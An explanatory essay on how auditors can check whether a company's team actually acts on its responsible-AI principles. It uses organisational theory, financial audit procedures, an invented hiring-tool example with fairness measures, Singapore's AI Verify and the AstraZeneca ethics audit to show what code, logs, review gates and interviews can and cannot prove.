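# Checking whether a company applies its responsible-AI values: what code cannot show, and what records, review gates and interviews can

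## What it means for a team to hold a value

A responsible-AI principle is a general value, such as fairness or accountability, that a company says it follows when building artificial intelligence. Companies usually publish their principles as a short list, and governments, professional associations and international bodies publish lists too. Publishing a list does not show that the people who build a system act on it. Buyers, regulators and company boards have reason to check whether they do, and the methods for checking come mostly from financial auditing and the study of organisations.

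Lists of AI principles multiplied from about 2016. Mittelstadt reported in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that at least 84 initiatives had produced one. An expert group advising the European Commission proposed four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and "explicability" (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and why it gave a result). *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) dates the principles of Google and Microsoft to 2018, Amazon's to 2023 and OpenAI's to 2025.

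The drug company AstraZeneca has a principle headed "Fair". *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (Wu, 2024) recounts how an outside auditor split it into two statements: that the company endeavours to use "robust, inclusive datasets", and that it treats people and communities fairly and equitably in the design, process and outcomes of its AI systems. Both statements are still vague. A company can meet the first by looking for inclusive data, even if it finds none, and nobody can tell whether it has broken the second without a definition of fairness. A commitment is a statement of what the company will do that is specific enough to be kept or broken, such as "We will compare results for men and women before every release".

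### Why a published principle proves little

The AI lists closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which have long guided doctors. Mittelstadt argues that the resemblance is misleading because principles work in medicine with support from the profession. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe the patient a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put the patient's interests first. They inherit centuries of debate about what a good doctor does. Ethics committees and professional boards turn broad principles into rules for particular cases, and a doctor who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise. AI developers have much less of this support. Their employers owe their main duty to shareholders, they come from many disciplines, and their professional associations can expel them but cannot stop them from working.

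Vague wording adds to the problem. Reasonable people can sincerely sign the same fairness principle while disagreeing about what fairness means, and the disagreement becomes visible only when somebody has to build something. One engineer may think a hiring tool is fair if it shortlists men and women at the same rate. Another may think it is fair if applicants with the same qualifications get the same score, whatever the effect on those rates.

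Mittelstadt also cites evidence on whether codes of ethics change behaviour. A meta-analysis of earlier studies found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. An effect appeared only where organisations built the code into their culture and actively enforced it. Another study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, one of the largest professional bodies in computing, had little effect on the day-to-day decisions of software engineers and students. The meta-analysis covers professional behaviour in general, so applying it to AI teams is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

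The comparison with medicine is out of date in one respect. Mittelstadt wrote that AI had no unified regulatory framework, but the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, which gives outsiders more ways to hold a company to account. The Act does not make AI development a licensed profession, and still no one can infer from a list of principles that a team uses them.

### A stated value, a procedure and a habit of deciding

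In an invented example, a team of 12 people builds a tool that ranks job applications so that recruiters read only the top ones. The team works under the principle "we treat applicants fairly". Last year it released 40 new versions of the tool to customers. The code contains a fairness test that compares how often the tool shortlists applicants from different groups, and the team holds a review before each release.

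This invented team has a stated value, the sentence about applicants, and two procedures, the test and the review. Whether it also has a habit of deciding in the applicants' favour depends on what the 12 people do when fairness conflicts with something else they want. Suppose a customer expects the new version on Friday, and on Wednesday the test shows a gap between older and younger applicants. Somebody has to choose between delaying the release and finding a reason why the gap doesn't matter. A team holds a value, in the sense an applicant would care about, when the value regularly changes choices like this one.

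A company can have any of these without the others. A small start-up may treat applicants with great care but have nothing in writing, because its founder used to be a recruiter and won't release a bad version. A large company may have a policy, a form and a committee, and still release whatever is ready. But the start-up's care depends on a few people and may end when they leave, which is a good reason to want a procedure as well.

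In *Theory in Practice* (1974), quoted at length in Gall's *Implications of Argyris & Schon's Theory in Practice* (2001), the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön observe that people asked how they would behave usually give their "espoused theory" of action, the one to which they feel allegiance. This may differ from their "theory-in-use", which governs what they do. Both have the same form: in situation S, to get consequence C, do A. A member of the invented team might say, "When the test shows a gap, we find the cause before we release." Someone who watched the team for a few months might infer a different rule: when the test shows a gap and a customer is waiting, run it again on another sample, and release if the gap shrinks. The team member need not be lying, since Argyris and Schön stress that people may be unaware of the mismatch.

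In *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (1991), Argyris later described a team of consultants who said they believed in continuous improvement. Their manager called a meeting about a recent project, invited an outsider the team trusted, and spent about three hours discussing his own mistakes. When he asked the consultants about theirs, they blamed the clients and their managers. Argyris concluded that people's espoused theory "has very little to do with how they actually behave".

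That goes further than the 1974 book, where the two theories "may or may not" be compatible, and the article's supporting cases come from management consultants. The weaker claim is enough for an auditor. If the theories sometimes differ, and the people involved cannot always tell, an interview about fairness will reliably reveal the espoused theory but only sometimes the theory-in-use. Working out the theory-in-use takes longer, and Argyris and Schön compare it to inferring a language's grammar from listening to people speak.

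*Organizational Culture and Leadership* (Schein, 2010) divides a group's culture into three levels. Artefacts are whatever a visitor can see or hear, including office layout, organisation charts, behaviour and published lists of values. The term is much broader here than in engineering, where it means things like code and test results. Espoused beliefs and values are what members say they care about and how they justify what they do. Basic underlying assumptions are beliefs so settled that members no longer notice or debate them. Schein's example of a mismatch between levels is Hewlett-Packard, whose "HP Way" promoted teamwork and consensus, while engineers in its computer division found they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

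Schein warns that artefacts are easy to observe but hard to decipher, and that visitors who guess at the assumptions behind them tend to project their own. An auditor who has spent years in banks may see few forms in the invented team's office and conclude that nobody is careful, or may see a thick binder and be too easily impressed.

Schein's account of how assumptions form suggests why fairness can be hard to establish as one. A proposal becomes an assumption when the group tries it and it keeps working until people forget they ever doubted it. Moral beliefs often can't go through that process because no results confirm them. The invented team, for example, rarely learns what happened to the applicants its tool rejected. Schein says such beliefs take hold only if members keep reinforcing them in one another, and that isn't automatic.

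The 12 people on the invented team may also have no common view. Schein (1983) argued in *Organizational Culture* that a group has a culture only once its members have solved problems together and taught newcomers the solutions, and that what they choose to teach is a test of what they share. An auditor could therefore ask the team what they told the last person who joined about fairness, and when it came up.

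### When policy and practice separate

The gap can also belong to the organisation as a whole. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations keep elaborate formal structures that do not control the daily work because outsiders expect them. An organisation with the right departments, policies and professionals looks legitimate, and legitimacy brings money and support whether or not the structures help the work. But the rules that satisfy outsiders are general and fit many particular cases badly. Enforcing them strictly would cause constant conflict and put the failures on record, so the organisation keeps the formal structure and lets people work in their own way. Meyer and Rowan call this separation of formal policy from what members do "decoupling".

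Meyer and Rowan's plainest example is a hospital. It can show that qualified doctors treat its patients by accepted procedures, which is what the public expects. This doesn't show how many patients recover, and Meyer and Rowan say that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

The paper is theoretical and uses hospitals and schools as examples, without measuring anything. Meyer and Rowan predict decoupling where outsiders reward the right appearance and cannot easily judge the result, which seems to describe responsible AI well. A rejected applicant cannot inspect the ranking the way a car buyer can inspect a car. Meyer and Rowan also say that the confidence people place in such structures is "in no way fraudulent", since staff are often doing their honest best around rules that don't fit. Decoupling alone therefore does not prove to an auditor that anyone acted in bad faith.

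They add that organisations of this kind tend to turn inspection itself into a ceremony. A review before each release could easily become one, with everyone attending and nobody expecting it to change the outcome.

### What an auditor does

In auditing, a control is a procedure meant to make sure that a company keeps a commitment. The invented team's fairness test is a control, and so is its review. Auditors judge a control's design, meaning whether it would work if people followed it, and its operation, meaning whether people did follow it properly over a stated period. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA, 2019) makes the same division for financial controls, defining an audit of a company's internal control over financial reporting as one of "design and operating effectiveness".

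Suppose the invented team's handbook also said that every three months, two recruiters from outside the team would take 50 applications that the tool had rejected, score them by hand, and report any disagreement to the head of product. This control is well designed because it names who does the work and when, and it could catch mistakes that an automatic test misses. Now suppose that nobody has ever done the review, because the person who wrote the rule changed jobs the following month. Someone who read only the handbook would still think well of the control, even though it has never protected any applicants.

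A control can also be followed consistently but badly designed. For example, a reviewer may sign off every release on time but see only a figure for overall accuracy, from which no one could spot unfair treatment of a group. Some controls should run only when something goes wrong, so an auditor who finds one unused has to ask whether it was ever needed.

To test operation, auditors need evidence of what people did. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies, describes seven procedures for gathering evidence. Four of them can readily be applied to a team's decisions, and the table lists these with their cautions. The cautions on inspection, observation and inquiry come from the PCAOB's *AS 1105*.

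| Procedure | What the auditor does | In the invented team | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines documents and other records | Reads the notes of last year's release reviews | Reliability depends on where a record came from and how the auditor got it |
| Observation | Watches people carry out a procedure | Sits in on the next review | Covers one occasion, and people may act differently under observation |
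| Inquiry | Asks people who know | Asks an engineer what happened the last time the test showed a gap | Answers from staff are not enough on their own to show that a control works |
| Reperformance | Carries out the procedure again, independently | Runs the fairness test on an old version and compares the results | Can confirm the result, but not what the team did about it |

The rule about inquiry fits what Argyris and Schön say about espoused theories, but auditors also worry that staff may have a stake in the answer.

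The Center for Audit Quality (2019) warns auditors that a sign-off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control was effective. Auditors have to examine the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate anything unusual, and the conclusions the reviewer reached. If the invented team produces 40 signed forms, the signatures alone show only that someone signed the forms. The number of forms adds little, because under the PCAOB standard more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

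These methods were developed for financial statements and do not transfer perfectly to checking values. Two people who rerun the invented team's fairness test on the same data should get the same number, but if they repeat the review, they may reach different, defensible decisions about whether a small gap should delay a release. An auditor can still establish whether the reviewers saw and discussed the gap, what reasons they gave, and whether the release changed as a result.

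This work produces assurance, a reasoned statement, backed by evidence, of how far others can rely on a claim. Assurance comes in degrees. The AICPA expects auditors to seek "reasonable assurance" about whether a company's financial controls have material weaknesses, which is a high standard but not certainty. For the invented team, an auditor might be able to give strong assurance that the fairness test ran before all 40 releases, but much weaker assurance that its results ever changed anyone's mind.

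## Reading the code first: what engineering artefacts can and cannot settle

An engineering artefact is anything the technical work leaves behind, such as code, data, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), test results or a log of changes. Auditors do well to read these before they interview anyone, because software produces many of them automatically, at the time of the event, and people rarely write the rest with an auditor in mind. Artefacts can settle a few questions almost conclusively, but they are weaker evidence for broader claims, such as a company's claim that its team treats applicants fairly.

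### What the artefacts prove

An auditor may want to check the claim that the invented team's fairness test ran before each of last year's 40 releases. The team's repository, which stores the code and its history, contains the test. The build system, which runs the tests and assembles each release, logs the time and result of every run. The auditor can match the 40 releases to 40 runs and rerun the test on a few old versions. If the results agree, there is little reason to doubt that the test ran. The auditor should still check which applicants it ran on, because a test that always uses the same 200 old applications could pass 40 times without showing much about the people applying now.

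The repository also keeps a history of saved changes, called commits, each with an author name, a time and the exact lines that changed. If somebody lowered the pass mark of the fairness test from 0.85 to 0.80 in March, the history contains the old line, the new line and the date. The name may not identify who made the change, because Git, the most widely used program for keeping these histories, lets people enter any author name, and colleagues sometimes share an account.

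Many build systems can refuse to publish a version that fails a test. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how to build responsible-AI principles into everyday machine-learning work, and describes several designs that block releases in this way. One "fails closed", meaning that a release goes ahead only if the required evidence is present and satisfies the rules, so a missing test result blocks it. An auditor can learn how such a block is designed by reading its code, but needs log entries from the days when it refused something to judge how it operates.

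Artefacts can also settle whether the model the team tested is the one its customers use. The usual check is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single number in the model gives a different one. If the hash of the tested model matches the hash of the model on the customer's server, the two files are, for all practical purposes, identical. Nirujan and colleagues describe a system that hashes the training data, the scripts that prepared them, the settings and the weights. It combines the results into one hash and stores that in a ledger the team cannot alter undetected. If someone later swaps part of the data, the recalculated hash will not match the stored one.

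Matching hashes don't show how the customer uses the model. The hypothetical team may have tested its tool assuming that recruiters read the top 50 applications. If one recruiter reads only the top 10, the effect on applicants may be quite different even though the file is the same.

All of this depends on the team having kept the artefacts. Nirujan and colleagues cite a study by Foalem and colleagues of 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explaining models. The projects' logs mostly covered technical matters such as training results and system performance. They rarely included fairness measures or results for subgroups, even though the developers had chosen to install such tools. Private companies may keep better logs, but an auditor shouldn't assume that they do.

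### Rejected options leave no trace

The invented team might have considered marking down applicants with gaps in their employment history, which would have made the tool look more accurate on past data, and then dropped the idea because people with such gaps are often parents or have been ill. That decision would be about the best evidence of a value that an auditor could hope for, but the code would not show it, because nobody wrote the feature. The code would look the same if the idea had never come up, or if the team had considered a fairer method and rejected it as too slow.

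Developers do write some of their reasons down elsewhere. For *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) read everything they could link to 63 commits from five widely used open-source projects, including commit messages, comments in the code, bug discussions and code reviews. They found the goal of the change for 61 commits, the need behind it for only 34, and any mention of alternatives for 9. No commit message mentioned an alternative. One message recorded only that the developers were dropping a networking feature. Separate bug discussions contained the reason, which was a crash on some Android devices, and the workarounds they had considered.

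These were ordinary technical changes, so the figures don't measure how often developers record ethical reasons. I expect a company team to do worse at recording reasons, because 12 colleagues in one office can settle a matter by talking, while open-source developers have to argue in writing with people they never meet.

Many teams use software that tracks their experiments, which makes it easier to find models they built and then discarded, but that software will not contain ideas that nobody built. Wu similarly objects that an auditor who starts after a model is finished misses which alternatives the developers considered for a contested design choice and why they chose the one they did. Wu proposes an "ethnographic audit trail", in which an observer documents the developers' work as it happens.

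### Someone chose the measure and the threshold

In the invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 in each group are qualified. The tool shortlists 50 men, of whom 45 are qualified, and 40 women, of whom 35 are qualified.

The team's test compares shortlisting rates, which are 50% for men and 40% for women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.80. The four-fifths test, a common rule of thumb in American hiring, treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The tool therefore passes, but it would have failed with one fewer woman on the shortlist.

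The tool shortlists 45 of the 50 qualified men (90%) and 35 of the 50 qualified women (70%). It rejects 5 qualified men and 15 qualified women, which fully accounts for the shortlist having ten fewer women than men.

Other measures give other impressions of the same 200 people:

| Measure | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | Ratio of 0.80, a pass |
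| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 45 of 50 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 points |
| Share of unqualified applicants shortlisted | 5 of 50 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | None |
| Share of the shortlist that is unqualified | 5 of 50 (10%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 2.5 points |
| Share of rejected applicants who are unqualified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 15 points |

A team that wanted a reassuring number could pick the third or fourth row and reasonably defend either choice. A recruiter who wants to avoid wasted interviews would care most about the fourth row, while a qualified woman would care about the second.

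In this example the team could satisfy every measure at once by shortlisting another ten qualified women, because the two groups contain the same share of qualified people. When the shares differ, some of the measures conflict for any tool that makes mistakes, and somebody has to decide which to give up. Somebody also decided who counts as "qualified", and if that label comes from the past decisions of recruiters who underrated women, even the 70% is unreliable.

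An auditor reading the code can see that it compares shortlisting rates and blocks a release if their ratio is below 0.80. The code does not show why the team chose that measure, or whether anyone discussed the one based on qualified applicants. The team may have used a software library's default, or calculated both measures and kept the one that passed. The auditor should calculate the missing measure independently, because the result shows what the team could have known. The version history may also help. If a developer deleted the second measure on the day it first showed a large gap, the auditor can ask about it in the next interview, since the timing alone does not establish the reason.

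### The same code fits several motives

The four-fifths test could be in the code because an engineer worried about applicants, a customer's contract required it, a lawyer asked for it, or someone copied a file from an older project that already included it. Any of these could produce the same dozen lines of code. Philosophers call this underdetermination, when the evidence fits more than one explanation and collecting more of the same evidence doesn't help to choose between them.

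Motive matters to an auditor because it affects what the team will do when circumstances change, as they are now changing in the United States. The four-fifths figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encouraged race-conscious decisions. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, then removed them from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent its own withdrawal plan to the White House for review. The National Law Review gives a projected effective date of January 2027 and notes that the withdrawal would not change how other agencies use the guidelines.

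A team that ran the test only to follow the guidelines will soon have less reason to run it. If the invented team sells its tool in the United States and still acts on the test two years from now, that would be modest evidence that it is motivated by concern for applicants rather than by the law. The evidence is only modest because customers may still want the test. Leaving the test in place without acting on the result would be weaker evidence, since old code often stays in a program because nobody bothers to remove it.

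### Next month, and outside the repository

A test result describes one version of a model on one set of data. Nirujan and colleagues point out that a model can get worse after release without any obvious fault, because the incoming data have changed. If one of the invented team's customers starts hiring for night shifts, different people will apply, and a ratio could fall from 0.80 in spring to 0.70 by autumn with no change to the code.

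The team's behaviour can drift too. One person can switch off a test with a one-line edit. The review also cites work by Leest and colleagues on monitoring systems that raise many alarms but give little guidance on what they mean. People lose trust in such systems, and some teams ignore them or turn them off. Forty releases over a year are much better evidence than one, but they can't settle what the team will do in the next release.

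Some of the decisions that matter most to applicants are never recorded in the repository. Managers decide whether to launch the tool, whether to sell it to a customer who plans to reject everyone below the cut-off without reading their applications, whether a deadline can move, and who works on what. If the head of product moves the only engineer who understands the fairness test to another project in May, the repository will show that the engineer's commits stopped then, just as it would if the engineer had gone on parental leave.

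Staffing affects the artefacts. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe a fast-moving industry in which people see documentation as time-consuming and optional, and developers often work on several projects at once. Thin records may therefore result from indifference or from a team having too much to do. The difference may matter little to an applicant, but the two problems call for different remedies.

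### How AI Verify separates tests from process checks

Singapore's AI Verify scheme, for example, does not rely on technical tests alone. Two government bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Personal Data Protection Commission, launched it as a pilot in 2022. It covers 11 principles, including fairness, safety and accountability, and companies can use it to assess themselves or have an outside auditor use it.

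AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* explains that, for technical tests, the company loads a saved model file into the toolkit along with the data each test needs. The toolkit treats the model as a black box, meaning it feeds in data and examines the outputs without looking at how the model produced them. The standard report includes technical tests for only three of the 11 principles (explainability, robustness and fairness), and no existing program can measure accountability from a model file.

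Process checks cover the rest, and much of fairness too. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* lists an outcome, a process for reaching it and the evidence that would support it. The company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation. For fairness, the technical test measures differences in error rates, using measures that the system's owner selects. Separate process checks call for documents showing how the company selected those measures and whether it consulted affected communities about the right definition of fairness. A company can therefore have a test result without a documented reason for its choice of measure, or the reverse.

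AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) illustrates this. It concerns a made-up company with a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. All three technical tests ran. Of 85 process checks, the company answered "yes" to 32, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. The fairness test found gaps between the two gender groups of no more than 0.04 on the measures the company had selected. But a strategy for selecting fairness measures is among the items the company had not fully carried out. Readers can see that the gaps on these measures are small, but they can't learn from the report why the company chose those measures.

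The report also leaves the company to decide whether a gap is small enough to accept. "Successfully run" means only that a test finished. The robustness test counts as successful even though the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26% when the toolkit altered the data slightly. A buyer who sees "3 / 3" on the summary page could easily mistake it for a perfect score.

AI Verify's separation seems right, and it is uncommon. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) found that few resources for evaluating AI cover both the process of making a system and the outcomes it produces. AI Verify's weakness is on the process side, where a "yes" means that the company reports having documentary evidence. For many items, a policy or a procedure manual would do. Such a document supports a claim about design, so the invented team's rule that recruiters check 50 rejected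 applications could earn a "yes" even though nobody uses it.

### The case for rules that software enforces

Some practitioners would draw the opposite lesson. They argue that if policies and manuals prove so little, companies should turn their commitments into rules that software enforces, and auditors should read the logs. According to an article from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, review boards and published principles "express intent, not proof". The article recommends records that show who or what made a request, which data the system used and whether it was allowed to, which safeguards were in force, and which version of the model gave the answer. A transcript of the question and answer is not enough, because it doesn't show whether any check took place in between.

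The technique behind this argument is "policy as code". Someone writes a rule in a form that a computer can evaluate, for example that the ratio of shortlisting rates must be at least 0.80. Before each release, the build system sends the relevant facts to a program called a policy engine, which compares them with the rule and returns a decision. The build system then goes ahead or stops. According to *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025), people can test and track versions of such rules, and the computer applies them consistently, with less room for human error.

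Each decision can leave a record. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI inside companies, requires each record to include at least the rule and its version, the facts the engine evaluated, the result, the time, and any exception or approval. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) proposes a log that links each entry to the previous one with a hash, so that editing or deleting an old entry breaks the chain. The log would also include overrides (decisions to go ahead despite a refusal) and who authorised them. Enforcing the rules would then produce the evidence, leaving no separate paperwork for people to neglect or embellish.

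This argument succeeds for narrow commitments. A rule that blocks a release leaves little room for decoupling, and it protects applicants whether or not anyone on the team cares about them. If the invented team had promised only never to release a version with a ratio below 0.80, an intact log of 40 decisions would be far better evidence than 40 signed forms.

How far the argument extends beyond such promises depends on what goes into the engine. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which itself proposes a logging method, states that the engine does not create the facts it receives, and that claims that no comparison of two fields can settle fall outside the automatic check, such as whether a code change matched a requirement written in prose. "We treat applicants fairly" is such a requirement. To make it enforceable, someone has to replace it with a number, which brings back every problem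 with choosing the measure. The tool that shortlists 90% of qualified men and 70% of qualified women would pass the 0.80 rule each time, with no errors in the log.

In ISACA's main example, an assistant answers a question about executives' pay for an employee who had no right to see the data. Software can check access rights well because they are usually yes-or-no rules that the company has set in advance. Fairness in hiring is harder to check because it can seldom be stated as rules of that kind.

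People can also change the rule. Suppose the pass mark was 0.85, a version scored 0.81 on Wednesday, and someone lowered the mark to 0.80 on Thursday. The engine would approve the release on Friday and record no override, because the version met the rule in force. The change would appear in the repository, or in the log if it records rule changes, as the one in *Governing at Machine Speed* would. An auditor who counted only overrides would conclude that the team had never made an exception.

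The more careful designs make limits of this sort explicit. *AIREP* (2026) separates evidence about a decision, evidence that the system carried it out, and evidence of the result, so that proof of one cannot pass for proof of another. It also shows where evidence is missing. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a tool that produces durable, tamper-evident receipts, and limits its claim to one recorded policy decision at a time. Neither design is meant to establish that the policy was good.

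The systems an auditor meets will probably also fall short of these designs. Many of the studies Nirujan and colleagues reviewed propose architectures or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic use. The log in *Governing at Machine Speed* is a proposal too. The paper cites a 2026 survey in which half of the organisations could not produce a complete record of access to their AI systems within one business day.

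Where such logs exist, an auditor interested in values learns most from the refusals, because a team could collect forty approvals without ever having to give anything up. If the software blocked three of the invented team's releases, the auditor can check whether the team fixed the gap, waited, overrode the block or changed the pass mark, and how many days each choice delayed the release. If a team repeatedly accepts late releases when it could change the rule, its behaviour is hard to explain only by a wish to look responsible, though a strict customer contract could still explain it.

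## Turning a principle into statements that evidence can settle

An auditor cannot check "we treat applicants fairly" against any record, because no entry could contradict it. Someone first has to turn the principle into statements that evidence could disprove.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifiable claim as one that is precise enough to be proved wrong and that people can use evidence and arguments to judge how likely it is to be true. Among the claims it gives as typical of AI developers, an auditor with the right documents and access logs could check "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", but nobody could do much to check "we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests". Brundage and colleagues also accept that some important claims cannot be verified.

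A method from safety engineering, common in aviation and nuclear power, separates claims, arguments and evidence. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and people often leave it unstated. In the invented example, the claim might be that the tool does not disadvantage women, and the evidence might be an overall ratio of shortlisting rates of 0.80. The argument would be that similar shortlisting rates mean similar treatment. Once written down, this argument is easy to challenge, because the tool had that ratio even though it shortlisted 90% of qualified men and 70% of qualified women.

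### The AstraZeneca audit

Ethics-based auditing means checking whether an organisation's past or present behaviour is consistent with ethical principles, which may require more than the law does. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through such an audit. They sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, separately from the auditors' interviews. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, so some caution is warranted, although he and Floridi are frank about what went badly.

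AstraZeneca published five principles in November 2020. It then wrote a compliance document that broke each one into statements, and outside auditors later applied these statements to the company. The document split "Fair" into two statements, about inclusive datasets and fair treatment. Wu credits the outside auditor with this split, but Mökander and Floridi, who were there, attribute it to AstraZeneca's document.

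A professional services firm, unnamed because of a confidentiality agreement, carried out the audit in the last quarter of 2021, and AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the work. The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance of AI and then looked at selected projects in depth. They wanted to know whether the company's procedures were sound and complete, and whether different parts of the company followed them. They interviewed key decision-makers and read sample documents. To explore the statement about inclusive datasets, for example, they asked how teams had collected, cleaned and processed their data.

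The auditors did not review any source code, datasets or model outputs in detail, which surprised some of the staff. One said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The audit still took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year.

Mökander and Floridi do not publish a verdict on each principle, so an outsider cannot learn from them whether AstraZeneca treated people fairly. They do report several problems that the audit exposed or ran into. People in some parts of the company still didn't know the compliance document existed. Researchers who worked with patients tended to think of risk as harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. When the auditors asked about the training data of a system that involved an outside partner, an employee who had tried and failed to get the data replied, "I don't know to be honest".

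Deciding which systems the principles covered was also hard. One manager objected that the department was "not doing any AI projects", only large-scale analysis with standard statistics. AstraZeneca dealt with this by listing examples. The rules covered an automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test during data analysis. This was practical, but it did not produce a full inventory of systems, and the auditors had to rely on the business to choose projects for close review. A department that picks its own projects will probably offer the well-documented ones, even without any bad intent.

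Mökander and Floridi conclude that an audit of processes can verify claims about how a company manages quality, but not claims about what its systems do to people over time. The two fairness statements were too vague to settle, even with more interviews.

### From principle to test

To make a principle testable, a company turns it into a commitment and sets up a control to make sure that people keep that commitment. The control leaves a record, which an auditor tests.

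A company can easily go straight from a principle to a tool and skip the commitment that should connect them. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes an assessment by Stanford University and the luxury group LVMH of a multinational with more than 50 business units. The company's technical teams had tools for measuring fairness but struggled to connect them with its charter of principles. Often nobody could tell the teams which measures mattered for a particular use.

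Suppose the invented team writes this commitment: "We regularly test our tool for bias and take appropriate action." The team could hardly break it. One test a year is regular, and a meeting about the result is an action. A usable commitment for the coming year might read:

> Before each release, the head of product compares the percentage of qualified men and qualified women the tool shortlists, and does the same for qualified applicants under 40 and those aged 40 or over. Each group contains at least 1,000 recent applicants whom recruiters judged qualified without seeing the tool's ranking. If either gap is more than 5 percentage points, we delay the release until the gap is 5 points or less, or until the managing director approves an exception in writing, with reasons. The head of product saves the results and the decision before the release. We have broken this commitment if we release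 a version without saved results, or with a gap of more than 5 points and no written exception.

This version specifies an owner (the head of product), a trigger (each release), a threshold (5 points), a record (the saved results and decision) and a consequence (the release waits). Its last sentence states in advance what would show the commitment to be false.

The remaining steps can go wrong in similar ways:

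| Step | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | "We treat applicants fairly" | The same sentence |
| Commitment | "We regularly test our tool for bias and take appropriate action" | The commitment quoted above |
| Control | Engineers keep fairness in mind while testing | The build system refuses to publish a version until it finds a results file and a decision |
| Record | A form with "bias checked" and a signature | A file with the model's hash, the date, both gaps, the decision, who made it and why |
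| Test | The auditor asks whether the team checks for bias | The auditor gets the list of releases from customers, looks for an earlier file for each, recalculates the gaps and follows up every gap above 5 points |

The principle is the same in both columns because a vague principle is fine as long as something precise follows from it. The auditor gets the list of releases from customers because the team's list might leave out a release that has no file.

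The number of applicants matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the tool shortlists 80% of qualified applicants in both groups. With 50 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 5 points in about half of all tests, and the team would soon stop trusting the alarm. With 1,000 in each group, that would happen in about one test in 200, but recruiters would have to judge thousands of applications by hand, which is a lot of work for a small company. The company might instead use 300 people in each group and a threshold of 10 points. False alarms would still be rare, but the test would miss most real gaps of 6 or 7 points.

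Evidence can settle whether the team kept to 5 points, but not whether 5 points is fair. An auditor can still find out who chose the number, what reasons they gave, and whether they asked any job applicants.

### Choosing what to check

"We treat applicants fairly" could lead to dozens of commitments, on subjects such as training data, appeals and what customers may do with the rankings. A team of 12 cannot check them all, so it needs a way to choose among them.

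One source of candidates is a framework from Microsoft. Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Maturity Model*, interviewed and ran focus groups with 90 specialists and practitioners about what separates more mature responsible-AI work from less mature work. They arrived at 24 dimensions, each with five levels from "latent" to "leading". *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025) presents the resulting framework as an initial step towards a maturity model. The dimensions fall into three categories:

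- Organisational foundations are mostly up to senior leaders, and include policy, budgets and incentives.
- Team approach covers how people work together, and how early they think about responsible AI.
- Responsible-AI practice covers the work itself, such as measuring risks and documenting decisions.

The descriptions of the levels are more useful to an auditor than the scores. In the dimension on why a company builds its products, a team at level 2 that finds a problem puts off the fix to a later release or indefinitely. A team at level 3 delays the release to fix at least the major problems. The invented team faced the same choice when its test showed a gap two days before a release. If an auditor has time to check only one commitment, the best one is probably about this choice, since the team has to give something up to keep it.

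Other descriptions, like any principle, need to be turned into statements that evidence can settle. For example, teams at the top level of the dimension on valuing responsible AI are described as having "a deep appreciation" of it, which no record could show to be false.

Vorvoreanu and colleagues warn against using the model to punish people and against calculating an overall score, because the dimensions depend on one another and some matter more than others. For example, good software tools do little good if leaders give nobody time to use them. The researchers recommend having both leaders and team members rate the organisation, and treating disagreements between their ratings as a signal. If the invented team's head of product puts the timing of fairness work at level 4 and the engineers put it at level 2, the auditor can start with that disagreement.

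The framework draws heavily on Microsoft staff and may suit large companies better than small ones. It records what experienced people regard as good practice. The research behind it did not test whether companies at higher levels treat anyone better. An auditor can safely use it to find questions to ask, but a high rating is weak evidence that a company treats applicants fairly.

### Harms that nobody listed

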